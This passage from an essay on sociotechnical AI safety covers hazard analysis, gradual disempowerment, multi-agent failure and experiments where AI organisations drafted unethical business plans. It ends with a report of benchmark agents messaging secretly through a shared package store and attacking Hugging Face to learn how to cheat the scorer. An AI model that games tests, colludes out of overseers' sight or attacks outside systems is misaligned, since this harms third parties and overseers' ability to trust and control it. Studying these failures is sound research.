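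System safety could supply a list of states to prevent, a person or program responsible for preventing each, and a record of why each requirement exists. It can also take little staff time. Mylius cites a Google pilot study in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

STPA works best when the analysts know what a system is for. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) discusses it in connection with a tool that predicts how leaking hydrogen spreads. The tool covers one gas in one kind of place, where explosion is an obvious danger. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies STPA to algorithms in public administration, where the hazards are less physical but analysts can still list them. One hazard is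 a decision that nobody can explain, which causes different problems for the caseworker, the citizen and the ombudsman.

The method must change for systems that learn their own behaviour. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts it to reinforcement learning. Analysts still begin with an intended purpose and a list of losses, but the control structure doesn't show how those losses could happen, so they experiment on the trained system to find out.

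A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. If people used one for 100 kinds of tasks in 50 kinds of workplaces, there would be 5,000 combinations to analyse. If each took as much work as Google's pilot, two part-time engineers would need about 2,000 years to analyse them all. Mylius expects much of the work to carry over from one analysis to another, and thinks language models could do part of it. But a tool that does this needs its own analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to one, and the hazards included a report that goes out with errors unresolved and a tampered description that steers the results.

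*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) avoids having to list every use. Its main example of a hazard is a model whose abilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards can handle. The system must then detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This requirement is clear, but meeting it depends on measuring the model's abilities, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how uncertain such measurements can be.

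The tradition can be applied to large problems. Investigators have used a related method to study the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, but only afterwards, when they knew what the losses were. An analysis of AI's future effects on society would have to name losses that nobody has seen yet. It could also show that the control structure has no top level. The FAA used its authority over Boeing badly, but no regulator has comparable authority over all the countries that develop AI.

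### Who decides what counts as a loss

A hazard analysis starts by listing the losses people want to avoid, and the list depends on whom the analysts ask. In his demonstration, Mylius found organisational causes that a purely technical test would miss, but all six losses he listed fall on the AI company. He notes that a full analysis might add others. Dobbe writes that system safety methods always redraw or reinforce power relations, and he wants vulnerable people to have a say in the design.

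Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, had raised a similar concern in the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the dominant technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the society around it, could truly limit the dangers. Such an approach can include alignment research, but alignment researchers wouldn't define the problem alone.

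Others have since argued for a broader definition. Chen (2023) recounts in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that US Vice President Kamala Harris wanted the term to cover threats to individuals, communities, institutions and humanity as a whole. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, including work on bias and privacy. However, a broader definition doesn't set priorities. A town with money for one inspector must still choose between testing the water and checking whether its adviser treats poorer districts fairly.

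### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Andrew Critch, who wrote *TASRA* with Russell, argued in 2024 that the safety of any technical advance in AI depends on the society that receives it. His main example is an obedient AI system, which does what its user intends and so can help that user build an unsafe one, for instance by writing the code. Better tools for understanding models help developers build new ones faster, and a truthful system will also answer questions from someone building a dangerous one. Critch adds that companies quickly use advances in alignment to ship products and speed up their own work, so these advances almost always bring powerful AI closer.

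He asks researchers to work out who will use their results and how, but he doesn't tell them to stop. He thinks an earlier arrival could even be safer in some circumstances.

The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes a related problem as a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes worth a lot of money before it becomes trustworthy. The speaker imagines a developer who can earn a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, but the developer keeps the money and bears only a tiny part of the risk.

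One reply to Critch accepts that obedient AI could destroy the world, but would describe this as successful alignment followed by disaster. On this view, work on obedience can still help in expectation. People giving obedient systems terrible orders add to $T$, the risk that would remain if every system were aligned. If the work reduces $S$, the rest of the risk, by a fraction $a$, after allowing for any harm from faster progress, and increases $T$ by a fraction $b$, the total risk changes by

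$$\Delta = bT - aS$$

The work reduces total risk whenever $aS > bT$. Suppose $a$ is a quarter and $b$ is a half. If $S$ is 8 per cent and $T$ is 2 per cent, total risk falls by one percentage point. If $S$ is 2 per cent and $T$ is 8 per cent, it rises by three and a half percentage points.

The reply therefore shows that researchers make no logical mistake when they work on obedience without studying its uses. But it helps only those who already believe $S$ is much larger than $T$. Even the essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, which argues that people can build AI that follows instructions and reports honestly, doesn't treat a good outcome as guaranteed.

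The value of $b$ also depends on who gets the research. Another commenter suggested that showing how to defeat a model's safeguards is very good for safety, because it alerts people to the danger. Someone replied that this is true only because the researchers publish their results. If only a disreputable company had those results, it could use them to get around the safeguards.

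## The objection that severe harm needs no misaligned AI

In 2021, Andrew Critch described how humanity could die out without anyone giving an AI system a terrible order. Other researchers have since proposed more ways AI could damage a society while doing what its users want. These proposals range from stories about extinction to court backlogs that officials already report, and they differ in how much they depend on misaligned AI.

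### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagines technology companies starting to sell software that studies a business's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so almost every industry automates.

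The most automated companies make deals faster than the rest and begin trading mainly with each other, in materials, property, construction and utilities. Critch calls this group the production web. Once its companies have robots that can build almost anything, they no longer need outside supplies. They replace nearly all their workers, with generous retirement packages. They also switch to digital currencies, because waiting for banks run by people wastes time, and regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit.

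People benefit from this at first because the companies sell them many goods very cheaply. That also makes the companies hard to challenge in court, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them for basic needs and the companies' facilities are well defended. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

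Critch then changes the details of the story, but it ends the same way. In a second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In a third, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

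He calls a pattern like this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who fills which role. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

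The twenty bottle factories could go through a similar process. Suppose automated management cuts the cost of a bottle from 20 cents to 17, and competition then pushes the price down from 30 cents to 19. An owner who keeps her human managers loses a cent on every bottle. If she closes, the other nineteen factories can make her bottles. A better-aligned controller wouldn't help her keep her managers, but a rule requiring human managers at all twenty factories would, at least until factories abroad undercut them.

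Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop because it pushes companies back towards automation whenever they depart from it. He thinks it is valuable, and arguably necessary, both to reduce this pressure and to give individual AI systems strong preferences against human extinction. He acknowledges that researchers still need to work out how much pressure is tolerable in any given industry.

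The early steps of the story need no misaligned AI. Managers adopt the software because it works, and governments relax their rules because they want growth. But the ending does depend on misaligned AI. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, and that people eventually realise these objectives are "misaligned" with their survival. If each company's AI did what its board wanted, a worried board could order it to stop draining the reservoirs, and it would stop.

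The story can reach the same ending with aligned AI only if something else keeps the boards from giving that order. Fear of competitors might stop a single board, but it is a weaker explanation once every board member is running out of water. In the third version, governments also could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and others have questioned whether aligned systems would let their owners get into this position. The story convincingly explains how people could come to depend on companies they no longer understand, but it is less convincing about how aligned systems could kill everyone.

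### How people could lose influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) considers how AI might affect the economy, culture and the state together, whereas earlier work, such as Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) and Brinkmann and colleagues (2023), studied parts of society one at a time. It argues that all three serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need someone to believe and repeat them. If AI can do these things more cheaply, people lose the influence that came from being needed, even if they keep the vote.

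Most people depend on wages and influence what companies produce by spending that money. Suppose households account for 70 of every 100 dollars spent, and companies and governments for the other 30. If AI replaces most workers and the households' share falls to 20 dollars, producers will cater more to whoever spends the other 80. They might build data centres instead of homes, for example.

Until now, people have created culture, such as songs and arguments, and decided what to pass on. A belief that ruins its followers' lives tends to lose followers. If AI systems write much of what people read and also choose what to recommend, an idea could spread widely without benefiting anyone who holds it.

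A government that relies on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens less. Suppose it gets 80 per cent of its revenue from people's work and spending and 20 per cent from AI companies. A general strike that halves people's work and spending would reduce its revenue by 40 per cent. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would reduce it by only 10 per cent. If the government also had AI systems to do the work of officials and police, it could ignore the strikers for much longer.

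People normally use their influence in one area to correct problems in another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for higher taxes on companies, and citizens with a bad government can strike or pay for an opposition newspaper. Both groups need to find out what is wrong and persuade others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these corrections could fail together, because companies with most of the money can shape both politics and what people read.

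A toy model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Score people's influence over the economy, culture and the state from 0 to 100. Each year AI takes 5 points off each score, and people use their influence over the other two areas to win back 3 per cent of those two scores combined. If all three scores equal $x$, the next year's score is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 5 + 0.03 \times 2x_t = 1.06\,x_t - 5$$

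If people start at 90, they gain 0.4 points in the first year and keep recovering. If they start at 80, they lose 0.2 points in the first year and more each year after that, until they have no influence left after about 55 years. But if people could win back 4 per cent instead of 3, they would recover from 80 too. The argument therefore depends on how fast AI erodes people's influence and how well people can resist, not only on whether both happen.

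### Evidence for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could happen without any single transformative advance in AI or any openly hostile system. They offer mechanisms and historical comparisons, which can show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is. They call for regulation, international coordination, and more research and data collection.

One comparison that proponents of this objection make is with states that live on oil or other natural resources. Rulers of such states can pay for police and public services without taxing most people, so they have less reason to give those people a say in government. But political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to autocracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is. A single country is weak evidence, but it suggests that strong institutions can survive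 a change in where a government gets its money.

Comparing an AI-funded state to an oil state could understate the danger, because oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, and AI might replace those people too. But an oil exporter can sell abroad however poor its own people are, whereas AI companies that sell to the public need customers with money. If a government relied on a few such companies, they might also gain power over it by threatening to move, which an oil field can't do.

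The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up and make each other worse. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. Her "perfect storm" thought experiment combines manipulation, economic disruption and loss of trust, among other harms.

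*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart in which more capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to live. The flowchart makes it easier to see where to intervene. According to the paper, much of the work will come after AI's release, in managing how societies adopt it and making sure people's needs are met. But an arrow from lost jobs to starvation assumes that no government pays benefits, so the flowchart describes one possible path and doesn't test whether events would follow it.

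The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, among others, assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. This assumption matters because if progress stopped when AI could do half of all paid work, companies would still need people for the other half, and a general strike would still hurt.

The early steps in the argument don't require misaligned AI. Employers will replace workers more readily if AI reliably follows instructions. A ruler who worries that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has a reason to prefer machines that obey. Alignment could therefore speed up the replacement of both workers and soldiers.

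But as long as the machines obey somebody, some people still have power. It would be terrible if a few owners and rulers took influence from everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not lose control unless they lost it too. Their AI might stop obeying them, which would be misalignment, or they might leave every important decision to it because competitors who did so kept winning. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to fully aligned AI only if the second can happen, and that depends on the same competitive pressure as Critch's story.

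### When writing to the government takes no effort

The best evidence of harm without misaligned AI is about the overloading of public offices, a much less dramatic harm. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) argues that officials can keep up with appeals, comments and requests because the effort of writing them limits how many arrive. With AI, writing one takes almost no effort, but officials often still have a legal duty to deal with each one.

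Suppose a town planner has 100 hours to read comments on a new bridge, and 100 residents send her one each. Every resident gets an hour of her time. If one resident uses AI to write ten different comments, he gets about nine hours and everyone else gets 55 minutes. The others now have a reason to send ten too. If they all do, each resident gets one hour again, but the planner can spend only six minutes on each comment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a congestion game. Nobody has broken a rule, and every comment may be polite and accurate.

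The paper's main example of an overwhelmed office comes from the aftermath of the 2020 US election. Activists sent local offices so many requests for public records that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. The example doesn't involve AI, so it shows how easily people can overload an office but not how much AI adds. The paper also argues a position and assumes from the start that AI is aligned, so it can't show how often aligned AI causes such problems.

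In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for actual cases of AI increasing demand for government services. They used language models to search for services in 12 countries and had a person check each case. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to have increased demand, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source that blamed AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met all three conditions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them.

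Some German social courts, which deal with disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The Australian government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests because of a wave of AI-written ones. In 87 per cent of the cases, AI wrote the text and people did the rest themselves, so the cases depend on something chatbots have done for years, not on agents that can find and submit forms on their own.

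Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to prove that AI caused the increases. Some began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and changes in the law or the economy also affect how many people write to the government. The researchers may also have missed many cases, since they counted only those that somebody had publicly blamed on AI. They describe the effects so far as moderate, with overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets.

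Aligned assistants that give honest advice could still overload a court. Suppose a claim for €1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of success, so it is worth €50 on average. If writing it takes a day that the claimant values at €100, she won't bother. If AI cuts that to €5 worth of her time, an honest assistant acting only in her interests should tell her to file. A court that can decide 100 claims a week can keep up with 90 new ones, but if AI raises that to 120, the backlog will reach 1,040 after a year. The next person to file will then wait more than ten weeks, even if her case is strong.

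Model developers can prevent part of the problem. In Brazil, people have used AI-generated medical certificates to apply for disability benefits, and a model that refused to forge them would make this harder. More reliable models would also put fewer invented facts into applications. But most of the cases Schmitz and colleagues found seem to involve ordinary people acting in good faith.

Some of the extra demand is a benefit. Complicated forms have long kept people from claiming money they were entitled to, and some governments have deliberately kept the forms complicated to save money. If AI helps a disabled person win an appeal she would never have written herself, the court has more work, but it has also done its job. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count the extra load as a threat to institutions, but it can also be evidence that an institution had been failing people unnoticed for years.

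Governments responded in more than half of the 84 cases. Japanese authorities, for example, used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues expect measures like fees and limits to stop most surges, but these also deter people who are poor or less comfortable with computers. The government will therefore probably keep working, but some people will find it harder to reach.

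### Harms that alignment methods may cause

Overload is one of seven risks in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a longer draft whose authors include Stuart Russell. They sort the risks by how each relates to alignment:

| Relation to alignment | Risks |
|---|---|
| Would remain however well developers aligned each model | Overloaded public offices; false or misleading content that spreads faster than people can check it; concentration of power |
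| Alignment methods help to cause it | A narrower range of ideas in public debate; chatbots that reinforce their users' beliefs; governments that take on a developer's values along with its model |
| Alignment research could reduce it | Decisions that nobody can check, partly because a model's stated reasons may differ from its real ones |

Training on human feedback favours replies that raters find helpful and uncontroversial, so models may express a narrower range of ideas than people do. If journalists, officials and voters all use similar models, their arguments may become more alike. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote with the help of an opinionated language model, and their own stated views moved towards the model's. This gives some support to the worry about culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though a change of opinion after one writing task may not last.

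Whether these harms count as effects of aligned AI depends on what people want from it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much. Raters may prefer flattery in the moment, but few people want an assistant that encourages their mistakes. By that standard the update was misaligned, because training on human feedback had failed to produce what users wanted. The draft acknowledges that withdrawing the update partly solved the problem, so researchers could reduce some of the risks in the middle row by improving their methods.

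### Police patrols that create their own evidence

Feedback can cause harm even when a program is simple and every record is accurate. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) studies the feedback loop that Großmann mentions, in which police software sends more patrols wherever earlier patrols recorded crime.

Suppose a town has one patrol and two districts, North and South. On any night, the patrol has a 60 per cent chance of finding a crime if it goes to North and a 50 per cent chance if it goes to South. The software chooses a district at random, in proportion to the crimes on record there. If $N$ and $S$ are the numbers of recorded crimes, the expected number of new records each night is

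$$0.6 \times \frac{N}{N+S} \quad \text{for North}, \qquad 0.5 \times \frac{S}{N+S} \quad \text{for South}$$

North's records grow faster because it has slightly more crime and because more records bring more patrols. In percentage terms, they grow 1.2 times as fast as South's. If both districts start with 10 records, North will have about 2,500 by the time South has 1,000. North would then get 72 per cent of the patrols, even though only 55 per cent of the crimes found would be in North if patrols were split equally. If the software kept running, North's share of patrols would approach 100 per cent.

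Ensign and colleagues proved that this kind of runaway can happen in their model, and found that adding crimes reported by the public weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes a related finding by Kristian Lum and William Isaac that PredPol, a popular policing program, predicted crime hotspots in predominantly Black neighbourhoods. New arrests there would become training data for later predictions. Residents could then face more stops and arrests than people elsewhere who commit the same offences.

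None of this requires software that pursues its own goal or resists its operators. But the police presumably want to know where crime happens, and the software gives them a misleading picture. Christiano would probably call this a mistake rather than misalignment. A more capable assistant might detect that the records partly reflect where the patrols went, and warn the police.

Engineers can also fix this particular problem without changing the police force or the law. Ensign and colleagues showed that changing the software's input data prevents the runaway and lets the software learn the true crime rates. One such change is to divide each crime the patrol finds by the chance that the software would have sent the patrol to that district. If the patrol goes to South only one night in four, a crime it finds there counts as four. The extra patrols in North no longer inflate its total, and the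 districts' shares settle at about 55 and 45 per cent.

The correction works only if somebody applies it. Because the uncorrected version keeps sending patrols where they are most likely to find something, a police chief whose budget depends on the number of recorded crimes might prefer it, and an aligned system would do as he asked.

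## Whether alignment survives in large numbers and in groups

The police in that example run one program in one town, but people may use a popular AI model a billion times a day. Even if the model failed only once in a million uses, it would fail a thousand times a day. If the developer made it ten times more reliable but people then used it ten times as often, there would still be a thousand failures a day. Alignment could also fail in groups, if agents that behave well alone behave worse together.

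### Rare failures in large numbers

A more drastic calculation imagines a million AI systems, each with a 0.9999 chance of never failing badly. The chance that none of them fails is

$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-100} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

which is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it predicts a catastrophe only if the failures are independent and any one of them is fatal.

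Suppose instead that only a fraction $q$ of failures are catastrophic, because people or other machines catch the rest. If $n$ systems each fail with probability $p$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-npq}$. With a million systems and a $p$ of 0.0001, there would be about a hundred failures. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would then be 37 per cent if one failure in a hundred is catastrophic, and 99 per cent if one in ten thousand is. Alignment research lowers $p$, while inspectors, backups and limits on what a system may do lower $q$, and halving either has the same effect.

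The risk also depends on whether the systems fail independently. If the million systems are copies of one model and all react in the same way, there is a 0.9999 chance that none fails and a 0.0001 chance that they all fail together. The average number of failures is still a hundred, but people can probably repair a hundred scattered failures more easily than a million at once.

Copies are also poor at checking each other. Suppose three controllers check every waste report, and each misses one false report in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same false report only one time in a million, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, they will all miss it one time in a hundred. For this reason, Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agreement among many agents may be little better than one agent's opinion.

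Failures also stop being random when someone is looking for them. Großmann cites a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that, under their assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour a model has some chance of showing. A bank that measured a model's failure rate on ordinary customers would therefore learn little about what a patient thief could achieve.

### What testing and proof can cover

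Testing can only roughly establish in advance that a model practically never fails. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million random tests without a failure, because $(1 - 10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.05$. The tests must also resemble real use, and the model must behave in them as it does elsewhere. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety tests.

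A mathematical proof would cover every possible input, but finding one can take too long. In a common type of neural network, each unit is either on or off for a given input. Once we fix which units are on, the network is easy to analyse, but 50 units have $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a quadrillion. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would need 36 years, and large language models have far more units. Good software can skip many combinations, but Katz and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

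No method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever take a particular action. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program will ever open a factory's waste valve. A programmer could write a controller that runs the checker on the controller's own code, then opens the valve only if the checker answers "never". Either answer about this controller would be wrong. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state they might reach, but this would take far too long. Großmann cites Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who extended the limit to monitoring by showing that no general method can decide, while a sufficiently flexible system is running, whether its next action will cause harm.

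These are worst-case results. Building a checker that works for every program is much harder than writing one program that somebody can check. For example, an engineer could leave the factory's controller unverified and fit the valve with a simple lock that lets it open only when the controller has sent a request and the waterworks has closed its intake. Each condition is either met or not, so anyone can check all four cases.

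Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed a much more ambitious version of this, Guaranteed Safe AI. It combines a model of the world, a statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that uses both to give a numerical safety guarantee. Großmann replies that the guarantee depends on the world model and the safety statement being right, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. The valve lock shows the problem on a small scale. It keeps waste out of the drinking water but still lets the waste kill fish, because the specification doesn't mention them. Such guarantees are less useful for jobs that are harder to describe.

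### How groups of agents can fail

Even a proof about each controller on the river might not cover what the controllers do together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a group of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two controllers notice a leak and each leaves the other to report it. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when the twenty factories kill the fish. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example by keeping the price of bottles high.

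Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures. The river examples here are illustrations.

| Factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may hide them | One controller knows that its tank leaks and the waterworks doesn't |
| Network effects | A small change spreads through the whole group | Nineteen controllers copy one mistaken water reading |
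| Selection pressures | Training or customers favour bad behaviour | Owners buy whichever controller made the most profit, and it also dumped the most waste |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to each other | Two controllers each set their price slightly above the other's, and prices spiral |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't rely on each other's promises | All twenty would cut their waste if each could trust the rest to do so |
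| Emergent agency | The group gains goals or abilities that no member has | Each controller knows one harmless fact, and together they can fool the town's meters |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers gain new ways in | A hacker takes over one controller and sends false orders to the others |

They argue that work on single agents won't necessarily remove these risks. Aligning each agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict if the owners want different things, and errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound in a network. They also point out that more and more AI safety plans involve several systems. The Google DeepMind plan, for example, uses AI to help supervise AI, which would fail if the two systems colluded.

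Hammond and colleagues present these as possibilities and say that researchers need new methods to learn how likely and severe they are.

### Organisations of AI agents

The most direct test so far comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to what they call AI organisations, which are groups of agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. Each comparison used the same model for both.

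In ten of the tasks, a consultancy writes a business plan for a client. The researchers based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants to earn more from loans and mentions that lower-income households and certain minority communities are often its most profitable customers. The agents in an organisation played managers, specialists and interns, and emailed each other. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing its plan.

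The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to pick the 50 news articles that would get the most views, and the researchers had arranged for false stories to attract more views on average. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In both tasks, the best result for the business was unethical.

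Seven AI models from different developers graded the business plans. They scored ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The researchers didn't need a judge for the software, because they could count the false articles and missed sepsis cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better for the business than single agents but worse on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics. This was partly because they refused more often and a refusal counts as highly ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points with all refusals removed. When asked to help the bank, one of the single agents refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested fairer loans and financial education instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. One organisation, which scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for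 business, proposed using postcodes to find poorer customers and keeping documents to defend the plan against regulators.

AI judges might simply favour cautious language, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the plans without knowing who or what had written them. They told the raters to judge what each plan would do if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the AI judges had given the same plans 0.85 and 0.42. The gap in the human ratings is somewhat smaller but still large. However, only one person rated each plan, and none of the raters was recruited as an expert in ethics.

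### Why the organisations did worse

The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was one cause. A manager split each task into pieces, and an agent with a narrow piece, such as a financial projection, often ignored the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Sometimes an agent added a warning to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it, apparently because its training to be helpful also made it helpful to its colleagues.

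In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system should limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. As a result, 88 per cent of the recommended articles were false. In the matching single-agent run, the agent built in a penalty for misinformation, but 20 per cent of the recommended articles were still false, far above the 5 per cent limit in its instructions.

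Reviewers didn't solve the problem. They tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, and Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent may have assumed ethics was someone else's job. The researchers report that simple remedies based on review failed to close the gap, but they give no results for these experiments. They also tried 90 versions of the organisation with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, which made little difference.

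These causes resemble those of the accidents that system safety engineers study. The agent making the financial projection is like the factory that empties its tank on schedule without knowing when the waterworks fills its reservoir. Giving every agent the full instructions might help, but the organisation would then lose some of the advantage of dividing the work.

### What a better model changed

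Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how much lower organisations scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

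The gap between single agents and organisations nearly disappeared for consultancy and sepsis treatment. In the news task, both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. Even in the consultancy tasks, organisations of Opus 4.5 agents occasionally produced very unethical plans.

Results for other models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, because its single agents also scored poorly. When the researchers graded it by OpenAI's published rules, differences appeared in only some tasks. Organisations of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails, so single agents frequently did better for the business too.

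The study supports the claim that good behaviour in a single agent doesn't always carry over to a group, but it doesn't show that this failure is typical. The researchers chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, relied heavily on AI judges, and mostly measured agreement with one developer's rules. All five models date from 2025, and developers have released more capable ones since. The results for Opus 4.5 also partly weaken the critics' case, because a better model removed most of the problem in two of the three settings without any change to the organisation, though identifying those two settings required testing the groups.

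Whether the organisations were less aligned also depends on whose wishes count. If we use Christiano's definition and treat the bank as the operator, the organisation that targeted poorer customers may have been the better aligned of the two. It was less aligned only if we judge it by Anthropic's rules, which protect people outside the conversation.

### Conformity, private talk and order

Großmann cites three more studies from 2026, each using a different standard for alignment. De Marzo and colleagues call an agent aligned when it follows the position it would take without the other agents. They found that pressure to conform can push a whole population towards the opposite position.

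Suppose ten agents answer a question in turn. Eight favour A and two favour B, but each agent follows the last two answers whenever those two match. If the two that favour B go first, all ten answer B, including the eight that would have chosen A on their own. If they go last, all ten answer A. Bajaj and colleagues found in practice that changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially change what the group decided, even though the models and prompts were identical. This finding doesn't depend on a particular definition of alignment, because the models' alignment, however defined, didn't change.

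Nakamura and colleagues judged agents against a shared cooperative objective. When the agents could talk privately, they sometimes began pursuing conflicting goals, and the group did worse, even though nobody had told them to collude. But agents that discussed colluding didn't always do it, so a monitor that read only their messages would sometimes raise a false alarm.

Großmann concedes that neither these studies nor Shen and colleagues' established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This weakens his claim that alignment doesn't compose. A strict test would have to start with agents known to be aligned, which is hard to establish given the limits on verification. The studies do show that a developer who tests agents one at a time can miss what they will do together.

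### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but some noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages and began to leave messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

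Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and didn't check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it noted any omissions important to its conclusions.

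The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and most of the agents that looked for another way had been assigned one of these programs. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers.

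### Misaligned agents or a group with its own norms

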